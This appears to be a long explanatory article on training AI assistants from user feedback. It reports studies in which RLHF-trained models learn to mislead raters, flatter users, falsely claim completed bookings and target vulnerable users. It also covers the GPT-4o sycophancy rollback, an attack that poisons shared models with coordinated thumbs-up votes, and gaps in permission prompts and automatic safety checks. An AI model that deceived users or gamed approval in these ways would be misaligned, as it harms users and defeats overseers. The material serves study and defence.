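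The results for planted errors are more reliable, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each reply. For real complaints, a model decided whether a revision had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed with human checks only slightly better than chance. Still, both tests suggest that models overlook some of the problems users point out. A team that discards the complaints a model disagrees with may therefore lose the most informative ones.

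Software also has to determine whether a reaction expresses approval. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a language model with 32 billion parameters write reactions and then classify them. It wrongly classified half of the polite complaints and half of the sarcastic remarks as approval, along with a quarter of the reactions in which someone settled for a poor result and 16% of those that only thanked the assistant for trying.

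A few such mistakes can do a lot of damage. Kongsilp ran a small shopping agent that trained each night on the attempts its simulated users seemed to approve of. In three of five runs, the agent's first night of training used one to three messages in which a user had politely given up. The agent learned to finish without buying anything, and its score fell almost to zero.

A later version of the reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only then classifies it as approval or disapproval. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups misread as approval from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of plain acceptances it recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the instructions used to build the new reader included an example almost identical to one of the messages the old one had misread.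 The users were also all simulated, so the error rates for real people could be quite different.

User feedback can't reveal what the user didn't know, even when it is interpreted perfectly. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see that the agent had failed to change their booking or order correctly, and they sincerely thanked it. As a result, 80% of the attempts the agent learned from were failures.

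Finally, the software has to determine which users a reaction should affect. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, it classified only 48% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that doesn't mean other people's pasta recipes should be vegan too.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) handle this by splitting each message into parts and asking whether a reply could ignore a part and still fully meet the original request. If the part can't be ignored, as with a factual correction, the model learns the change for everyone. If it can, as with a request for a cooking analogy, a separate adapter learns when that sort of change is appropriate. The model learns nothing from unrelated requests, such as "now write me a poem". A thumbs down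 has no parts to split, so it still needs a follow-up question.

### A button that changed little

Collecting judgements is pointless if they don't affect what people see. The best-known study of this, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), predates today's chat assistants. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers to use a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. Depending on the volunteer, pressing the button sent YouTube a "dislike", used another of YouTube's own controls, or did nothing.

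Mozilla counted a recommendation as unwanted if it resembled a video the person had rejected. Compared with the button that did nothing, "dislike" prevented only 12% of unwanted recommendations, "not interested" 11%, removing the video from watch history 29%, and "don't recommend channel" 43%. YouTube objected that it doesn't intend these controls to block whole topics. That is a fair point about the measure, but people who press "dislike" may well expect it to do more than YouTube intends.

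Mozilla's comparison is worth copying. A team can randomly assign some consenting users to a group whose button presses it stores but temporarily doesn't act on. If the other users don't see fewer replies they dislike than this group does, the button isn't working, however many people press it.

### What to tell people about training

In most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined, users couldn't tell what would happen to their feedback, who would see it or what other data the company would collect with it. If there was a notice, it usually appeared only after the user had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and in some cases after the product had already sent the feedback.

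Many of the 13 testers expected eBay to receive the conversation along with their rating. Only two mentioned data they hadn't entered themselves, such as their location or purchase history. Most weren't worried about being identifiable, and some wanted eBay to be able to contact them. But their lack of concern isn't a good reason to leave out information about what eBay receives, because people can't object to something they don't know about.

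Before a product sends a rating, it should tell the user:

- **What it sends.** This includes the request, the reply, any earlier conversation and any account details.
- **What the rating may change.** It could affect only this user's replies or train a model that everyone uses.
- **Who may read it.** Users should know if this includes outside contractors or the company that supplies the model.
- **How to withdraw it.** Deleting a stored rating doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already trained on it.

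For a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, a notice of two or three sentences is enough: "This sends us your question and this reply. Our staff may read them, and we may use them to train the model for everyone. You can delete your rating later, but that won't change models we've already trained." The notice should promise an improvement only if the team uses the ratings, and Au says most teams don't.

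Implicit feedback needs a clearer notice, because a programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion may not realise that doing so also trains a model. The notice should appear when the person first turns suggestions on, and should let them refuse training and still use the product. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, which would add to the selection bias. The team can reduce this bias by sending a short optional survey, which it won't use for training, to a random sample of those who refused.

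## Detecting when approval rewards the wrong behaviour

In 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't. People were judging clips of the hand, as in the backflip experiment, and OpenAI reported that the hand misled them by moving between the camera and the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth.

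Asking five other people to watch the same clips would probably have confirmed the mistake, because people were already giving honest judgements of what the camera showed. The lines worked because they changed what people could see.

Text can mislead in the same way. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the only way to tell whether text that looks sourced really is sourced is to check, and that the usual ways of collecting preferences skip this step because it is expensive. If a reader sees three neat references and presses thumbs up, the software records the same approval whether or not the references exist.

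### How training widens the gap

A judgement records how good an output seemed when someone judged it, which may differ from how good it was. If a team uses judgements only to measure quality, this difference makes the measurement somewhat inaccurate. Training on the judgements widens the difference, because it pushes the system towards whatever people approve of, including outputs that only seem good.

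Suppose an assistant gives three kinds of reply. People approve of 90% of the correct replies, 20% of the obviously wrong ones and 95% of the convincingly wrong ones, which sound more confident than the correct ones. The table shows the results of applying the usual RLHF rule with approval as the reward. A lower β lets training move the model further from the original.

| | Before training | Light training (β = 0.1) | Heavy training (β = 0.02) |
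|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 81% | 36% |
| Obviously wrong | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Convincingly wrong | 10% | 19% | 64% |
| Overall approval | 77% | 91% | 93% |

Light training helps because it removes the mistakes that people notice. Heavy training more than halves the share of correct replies, yet approval still rises, so a team that tracked only approval would see steady progress. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out general conditions under which preference data biases the reward and the biased reward changes behaviour.

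### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

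OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

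Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

For example, suppose the main signal deducts 1 point from a flattering reply, and each of three changes raises the reply's score by 0.4 points. With any one change, the reply still loses 0.6 points. With two it loses 0.2, but with all three it gains 0.2, so testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

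OpenAI's checks before the release gave mixed results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off; some were more concerned about tone and style; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems |

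OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it in an A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision. The test was very unlikely to reveal a problem with the training, because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These largely reflect user approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the model to win.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B test results look good.

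The thumbs signal probably contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much, because neither post states how much weight the signal had or whether OpenAI retrained the model without it.

Fortune (2025) reported another explanation for the sycophancy. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, blamed the earlier wording. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt to suppress the behaviour, so a difference between the two versions doesn't show that the earlier one caused it. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had trained and released a sycophantic model despite its published guidelines against sycophancy.

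*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, blames lapses in quality control. It also describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for someone pretending to have an eating disorder, who had asked for them. A person who really had the disorder might well have given the response a thumbs up.

### Better work, lower ratings

The opposite error is to penalise help that people don't enjoy. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 people each wrote two business briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, 153 people, chosen at random, had to plan before the assistant wrote a draft, using on-screen panels that asked who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how to divide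 up the work. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window beside the document. Everyone wrote the second brief without the panels.

| First brief | Effect of the panels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, scored by a language model from 1 to 4 | +0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Quality, scored by people on a sample of the briefs | +0.44 | 0.16 to 0.72 |
| "How helpful was the AI?", from 1 to 5 | −0.34 | −0.51 to −0.17 |
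| Feeling of control | −0.25 | −0.49 to −0.02 |
| Mental workload, from 1 to 10 | +0.75 | 0.38 to 1.11 |

A team that chose between the two versions by their helpfulness ratings would have dropped the panels, although they led to better briefs.

People with the panels may have had good reason to rate the assistant as less helpful, since they spent 28 minutes on the first brief instead of 16. But they also wrote slightly better second briefs, without the panels and in about the same time as everyone else. They rated the assistant before starting the second brief, so their ratings couldn't take this benefit into account.

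The size of the improvement is uncertain. The human raters saw the briefs with their original formatting, and the extra headings in those written with the panels may have impressed them. The language model scored plain text, and its scores showed a much smaller difference. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. They also didn't train a system on the ratings, so the experiment shows a gap between approval and quality but not how far training would widen it.

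Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a related gap by testing the same model under four conditions. The researchers told it to put accuracy first in one condition, told it to be sycophantic to different degrees in two, and added no instructions in the last. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions in an automated test, the model's accuracy was 81.9% with the accuracy-first instructions, 59.6% with no added instructions and 8.7% with the most sycophantic ones.

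The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the four versions of the assistant, and another 198 each use one for feedback on their emails. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the ordinary version and the most sycophantic one did not differ significantly, although the two versions were 51 points apart in accuracy under pressure.

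This is less alarming than it sounds, because tasks involving opinions and emails gave people little opportunity to notice factual errors. People also wrote about equally good emails with all four versions of the assistant, so preferring the agreeable ones didn't measurably worsen their emails. But ratings from everyday tasks may not reveal even a huge loss of accuracy on other tasks.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a weaker version of the same pattern for an AI system that reviews research papers. In 38 sessions, people found the system less helpful when they found it more critical. The correlation was weak, and people rated the section on weaknesses least accurate, so some of the harsh criticism may have been wrong.

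### When mistakes become harder to spot

In theory, training on approval could also make a model better at hiding its errors, because the errors that remain after training are those that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with about 150 hours of human judgements. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other, it wrote a program.

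The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose the better of two replies, and the other on careful judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests.

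| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. The arguments had become more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. The programs were harder to read, but even incorrect ones often passed every test the students wrote.

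The judges' task was hard from the start. Guessing between two options gives a 50% error rate, so at 40.8% each answer carries only about 0.02 bits of information if the errors are random. At 48.2%, it carries less than 0.001 bits. At 58.5%, reversing every answer would lower the error rate.

However, these figures may be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. They argue that these bugs may explain a significant part of the results. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

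Quoting the 24-point rise in wrongly approved answers as a typical effect of RLHF would therefore be wrong. Measuring wrong approvals is still useful, because the overall approval rate can rise when people approve more correct outputs or more wrong ones, and only a comparison with known answers can distinguish the two.

### Targeting the users who are easiest to please

A model that can tell its users apart doesn't have to mislead everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. They repeatedly collected verdicts on the latest version and updated it with KTO, the method for unpaired verdicts. The model had already had safety training and started out behaving well in nearly all cases. It learned harmful behaviour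 within a few rounds:

- **Personal problems.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk people out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
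- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the personal-problems setting more realistic by having most users reward honest advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

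The usual safeguards worked poorly. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they reduced the harm only a little. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer people away from making them, which is harder to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that training models to produce true statements can inadvertently reward subtler deception.

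Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks missed much of the problem. Scores often hardly changed, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the scores but didn't remove the harmful behaviour.

The study's main weakness is its simulated users. Language models played them, with instructions that made some users easy to exploit, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

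There seems to be no direct replication, with or without real users. Williams and colleagues cited the study by Wen and colleagues as human evidence for a similar effect, so the later critique weakens that support. Micah Carroll co-wrote both the Williams study and the critique. The booking result is better supported, since Kongsilp's simulated customers also thanked an agent for changes it hadn't made.

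### Votes meant to corrupt a shared model

People gave honest feedback in the cases so far, but someone can also vote dishonestly. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a user with no special access can change what a shared model tells everyone if the company trains on user votes. The user prompts the model to produce replies containing a false claim or a bad habit, then gives those replies a thumbs up. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the claim or habit in ordinary conversations.

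The researchers tested this on small open models with about 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model had to choose between a true and a false statement about financial news. It chose the false one 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after training on 100 corrupt votes and 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of corrupt votes mattered more than their share of the total, so a popular product can't rely on its honest users' votes to outweigh them. The model's score on a general knowledge test changed little, so a routine check of its abilities would miss the attack.

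The effect was less consistent when the model wrote its own answers. With 200 corrupt votes out of 2,000, it used an insecure programming habit in 60% of its solutions but didn't repeat invented facts. Invented facts appeared in 16% of answers when 5,000 out of 10,000 votes were corrupt. The figures with DPO were much lower, at 11% for choices between two statements and 5% for open answers, although the paper calls the results comparable. Commercial services may have protections that the researchers couldn't test.

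Hillel and colleagues call for better defences but don't test any. Their results suggest four places to start:

- **Limit the number of votes that count from each account and on each topic.** A limit on an account's share isn't enough, because 100 votes out of 10,100 is only 1%.
- **Don't let votes settle facts.** A vote is good evidence that someone liked the tone of a reply, but a factual claim needs a source.
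- **Count near-identical requests once.** An attacker has to repeat the same lesson many times.
- **Question the new model before release.** The team can list claims and coding habits that received many votes from few accounts, then compare the old and new models' answers.

Someone with many accounts can get around the first limit, so the last check is needed as well.

### Would richer feedback solve this?

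Replacing the thumbs button with a more detailed form of feedback would not necessarily prevent these failures. Someone who believes that the robot hand is holding the object will praise the grasp in a written comment too. Several of the studies already collected more detailed answers. Wen and colleagues' judges stated how confident they were on a five-step scale, and the programmers among them could run tests. Kewenig and colleagues' participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale. Williams and colleagues expect any form of feedback to be at least somewhat imperfect and open to exploitation.

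Richer feedback could even make targeting easier, since comments reveal more about a user than clicks do. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge it. They also expect the problem to get worse if each user has a separate model. Designers should therefore check an adapter trained on one person's judgements more often than they would check a shared model.

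More detailed feedback helps when people know something that the button can't express. For example, someone might like a reply but not have checked its dates. A single thumbs-up can't show both, but asking "Did you like it?" and "Did you check it?" separately would. Wen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit. If people lack the information they need, the designer has to supply it, such as by adding white lines to a video, showing the airline's record of a booking or giving raters AI help.

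### Checks for each failure

| Failure | Warning sign | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only look right | Approval rises but measured quality doesn't | Careful raters judge a random sample using information that users didn't have |
| The model flatters people | Testers are uneasy although ratings are good | Challenge correct answers and count how often the model gives in; look at later outcomes |
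| Useful help gets low ratings | Ratings and the quality of finished work move in opposite directions | Grade the work, including a later task without the help |
| Mistakes become harder to spot | Ordinary raters approve more of the wrong outputs | Repeat a test with known answers after every update |
| The model targets vulnerable users | Approval jumps in one group | Report results by group; send the same request from different kinds of user |
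| Users corrupt the model with votes | A few accounts vote repeatedly on similar requests | Limit votes per account and topic; test the affected claims |

**Audits.** Two people should judge each reply in a random sample, one as quickly as a user would and the other with time, sources and tools. The team can then count the wrong replies that the quick judge approved. If a harmful behaviour affects 2% of conversations, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of missing it, and a sample of 150 has about a 5% chance. For a behaviour that affects one conversation in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 conversations for the same 5% risk. These figures assume that the careful judge recognises every case. Experience with AI isn't enough to ensure this, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who use AI often are just as easy to deceive as other people.

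Random sampling is also inefficient for finding rare problems. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious outputs from the conversations used in training, because targeted behaviour may not appear anywhere else. A team could start with the replies whose predicted approval rose most in the latest update.

**Delayed outcomes.** Where records of the outcome exist, they are better than opinions. An airline's system shows whether a booking went through, even if the customer was grateful for help that failed. Where only people can report the outcome, the team can ask a random sample a week later what happened after they followed the advice. Many won't reply, which can reintroduce selection bias. Only about half of Kewenig and colleagues' participants completed a survey three days later. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is an improvement on counting thumbs-up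 and thumbs-down ratings, but people can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time. Waiting also slows training. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight instead, which can help only as far as the simulated consequences resemble the real ones.

**Results by group.** Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and their approval rises from 30% to 95% when the model starts to encourage them. Overall approval rises by 1.3 points, which looks like a modest success. The 65-point jump is obvious in a chart by group, if the team has chosen the right groups. For groups nobody has recorded, it can help to send pairs of requests that differ only in what the user reveals about themselves, and compare the advice.

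Teams also need to measure what people do afterwards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did this with people in the US, the UK and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. The researchers recorded how often the model used manipulative techniques and how people's beliefs and decisions changed, including decisions with real stakes. Recording both helps because a count of techniques could miss a new one, and a team might not know what caused people's decisions if it measured nothing else.

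**Limits on any one signal.** A limit on approval has to cover everything that rises with it. In the invented version of the GPT-4o update, a separate limit of 0.4 points on each change would have allowed all three, and flattery would still have produced a net gain. A joint limit of 0.8 points would have made it a net loss. The limit should apply to the points a signal can contribute as well as its weight, since a reply that scores extremely well on a lightly weighted signal can still win. The limit works only if the main signal measures something other than approval, such as whether the answer was correct.

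## Helping people judge work they cannot check alone

White lines solved the robot-hand problem because anyone can recognise a grasp once they can see depth. A long proof, a large program or an agent's plan for reorganising a company's files is harder to judge, because people can see all of it and still not know whether it is right. Pressing yes or no takes a second, but choosing the right answer may be very hard. In tests by Wen and colleagues, readers did only a little better than guessing, even before the model was trained with RLHF.

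If people judge correctly 60% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.03 bits of information. At 88%, it carries up to 0.47 bits, about 16 times as much. Designers can keep the same button and try to raise accuracy by changing what people see before they answer.

### How debate works

One proposal is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei described in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It goes like this:

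1. Two AI agents take opposing sides on a question or a proposed action.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true, useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both agents get better at winning.

The person judging gives a single verdict, after the agents' argument has narrowed the question. Suppose agent A claims that 1,024 invoices add up to £310,000, and agent B disagrees. A must give a subtotal for each half of the pile, and B picks the half it disputes. A then splits that half, and so on. After ten rounds they are arguing about one invoice, which the judge checks. If A's total was wrong, at least one of its two subtotals must also be wrong, because they have to add up to the total. B can therefore trace the error to a single invoice. If A's figures were right,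 B ends up disputing an invoice that plainly shows the amount A gave.

A judge who can do only limited checking can settle questions in NP, a class of problems where a correct "yes" comes with a proof short enough to check. Irving and colleagues argue more generally that, in theory, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE by judging a debate in which both sides play optimally. PSPACE covers everything a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe it is far larger than NP.

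Optimal play is a strong assumption. In the example, it requires B to spot the wrong half every time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) weakens this assumption by designing debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing power. The judge in that proof is still a formal procedure, which doesn't get tired or misread evidence as a person might. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as eventually narrowing to an easily verified claim, but many real questions, such as whether a reorganisation will annoy the staff, may not contain one.

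In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a small image classifier as the judge instead of a person. Agents argued about handwritten digits by revealing pixels to the classifier. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Debate with human judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the best result with human judges. People answered questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. They got 60% right without help and 88% right after reading a debate. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotes were genuine, so the judges had some evidence they could trust.

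Results have been much weaker elsewhere. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't make judges more accurate at questions about long texts. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges and found that, when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge to draw on, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

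*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many of them already had firm opinions. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with "consultancy", the usual comparison, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong.

The newest experiment, by Carro and colleagues, had 507 participants across all its conditions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological topics few people know well, in three turns each of at most 100 words. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

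| Format | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate moved people toward the right answers, but it is less clear that it left them much more accurate than a coin toss. Final accuracy in the single-judge debate group was 57.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%, based on the group size of about 92 that the percentages imply. At that accuracy, a verdict gives less than 0.02 bits of information about the correct answer. The paper also says that the benefit extends to related questions, but the result behind this claim, 58.4%, doesn't differ significantly from guessing.

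Two of the findings are still useful to a designer. Groups of judges who voted did better than single judges, and letting them discuss the debate afterwards did not improve their accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after). People also had some idea of when they were right. Of the judgements made after a debate with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were correct, compared with 61% of all judgements. Asking for a second tap, "sure" or "not sure", therefore seems worthwhile, at least for weighting the first answer.

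The gap between 88% and 57.6% is probably mostly due to whether the judges could check anything. Khan's judges could rely on real quotations. In the newest experiment, both sides could make confident statements about an unfamiliar technology, and the judges had nothing to check them against. Debates in a real product should end in something people can look up, such as a line of a contract or the output of a test.

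Debate may also work less well as AI systems become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

### Critiques written by a model

Critique is a one-sided version of debate that takes fewer resources. One model produces the work, another lists its flaws, and a person uses the list to judge the work.

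AI-written critiques can help people find many errors. In OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

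Whether imaginary bugs cancel out the benefit depends on what the team does with the verdicts. Take 100 programs, 20 of them faulty, with invented rates for a reviewer:

| | Alone | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Sound programs rejected | 4 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 14 | 16 |
| Information per verdict | 0.16 bits | 0.22 bits |

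The reviewer makes more mistakes with the help of critiques, but each verdict is better evidence of whether the program works. The critiques would therefore suit a team that wants to keep faulty code out of a hospital, though a team that counts only overall agreement with an expert would drop them.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments with single advisers, in which stronger advisers persuaded judges more often but made them less accurate, because the advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time. A critic that must find fault with everything similarly argues for the wrong answer whenever the work is sound. Designers can let the critic answer "no problem found" and, when it does report a problem, require it to name the line and give an input that makes the program fail. They should also mix some correct work into the queue and count how often people reject it.

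### Splitting one judgement into several

People can sometimes check every part of something they can't judge as a whole. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* calls this factored cognition, in which a person breaks a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete 60 folders from a company's shared drive. "Is this plan safe?" invites a guess. An office manager could answer these instead:

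- Are all 60 folders inside "Old projects"? (The screen lists them.)
- Does each one have a backup from this week? (The screen shows the dates.)
- Has everyone left them unopened for a year? (The screen shows the last time anyone opened each one.)
- Could someone restore them within 30 days? (The screen shows the drive's deletion settings.)

Each answer is still one bit, and a "no" also shows what has to change. A thumbs down on the whole plan would not.

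Mistakes add up, though. If people answer each question correctly 95% of the time, they get all four right 81% of the time. With 20 questions, that falls to 36%. Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer raises it to 86% if their mistakes are independent, but this takes 60 answers.

Somebody also has to think of the questions. If the payroll program reads a template from one of those folders every December, all four answers could be "yes" and the plan would still be a disaster. Debate helps here because the opposing agent has a reason to bring up the payroll program. Debate also follows only the disputed branch, so the person might have to answer one question instead of 20. For routine plans, a fixed checklist with an "Is anything missing?" box for people who know the office is simpler.

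### Permission requests

An agent that asks "Allow this command?" also gets only one bit of feedback, a yes or no, and the person answering often can't tell what the command will do. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how people respond. The Decoder and Blockchain News report other figures from an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code.

| Claude Code users in figures published in 2026 | Figure | Reported by |
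|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved | 97% (93% in an earlier post) | Anthropic |
| Interactive sessions that start with prompts switched off | 25% | Anthropic |
| Users who have bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Anthropic |
| New users' sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | The Decoder |
| The same after about 750 sessions | Over 40% | Blockchain News |
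| Turns in which users interrupt Claude | About 5% when new, 9% when experienced | Blockchain News |

Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead let the agent run, stepping in when something looks wrong. Stepping in at least shows that they were watching.

When people approve almost every command, their answers carry little information, and most of it is not about danger. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and 3% of safe ones. A "yes" then lowers the chance of danger from 1% to 0.89%, and a "no" raises it to 4.4%. Each answer provides about 0.2 bits in total but only 0.0015 bits about whether the command was dangerous, so a team would need nearly 700 answers to get one bit about danger.

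Habit makes this worse. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By then, they refused dangerous commands barely more often than ordinary users refuse commands of any kind.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. People rarely overstate their own carelessness, so respondents were probably less careful than these figures suggest. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which suggests that they can still review important requests carefully if the software doesn't use up their attention on trivial commands.

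### Asking less often

Software can skip approval requests when little can go wrong. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can read anything and edit files inside the user's project without asking. They always need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because they could otherwise change their own permission settings. Another option is a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent can act freely. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84%.

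If 1,000 prompts include 10 dangerous ones and the filter removes 840 safe ones, people see only 160 prompts, and the dangerous share rises from 1% to about 6%. The risk is that the filter will also remove some dangerous prompts, which nobody will then see. Claude Code's automatic check uses a model to review actions that could do real damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had tried in real sessions. It blocked 89% of the commands planted in the tester study, far more than people who were clicking through prompts. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

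*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task.

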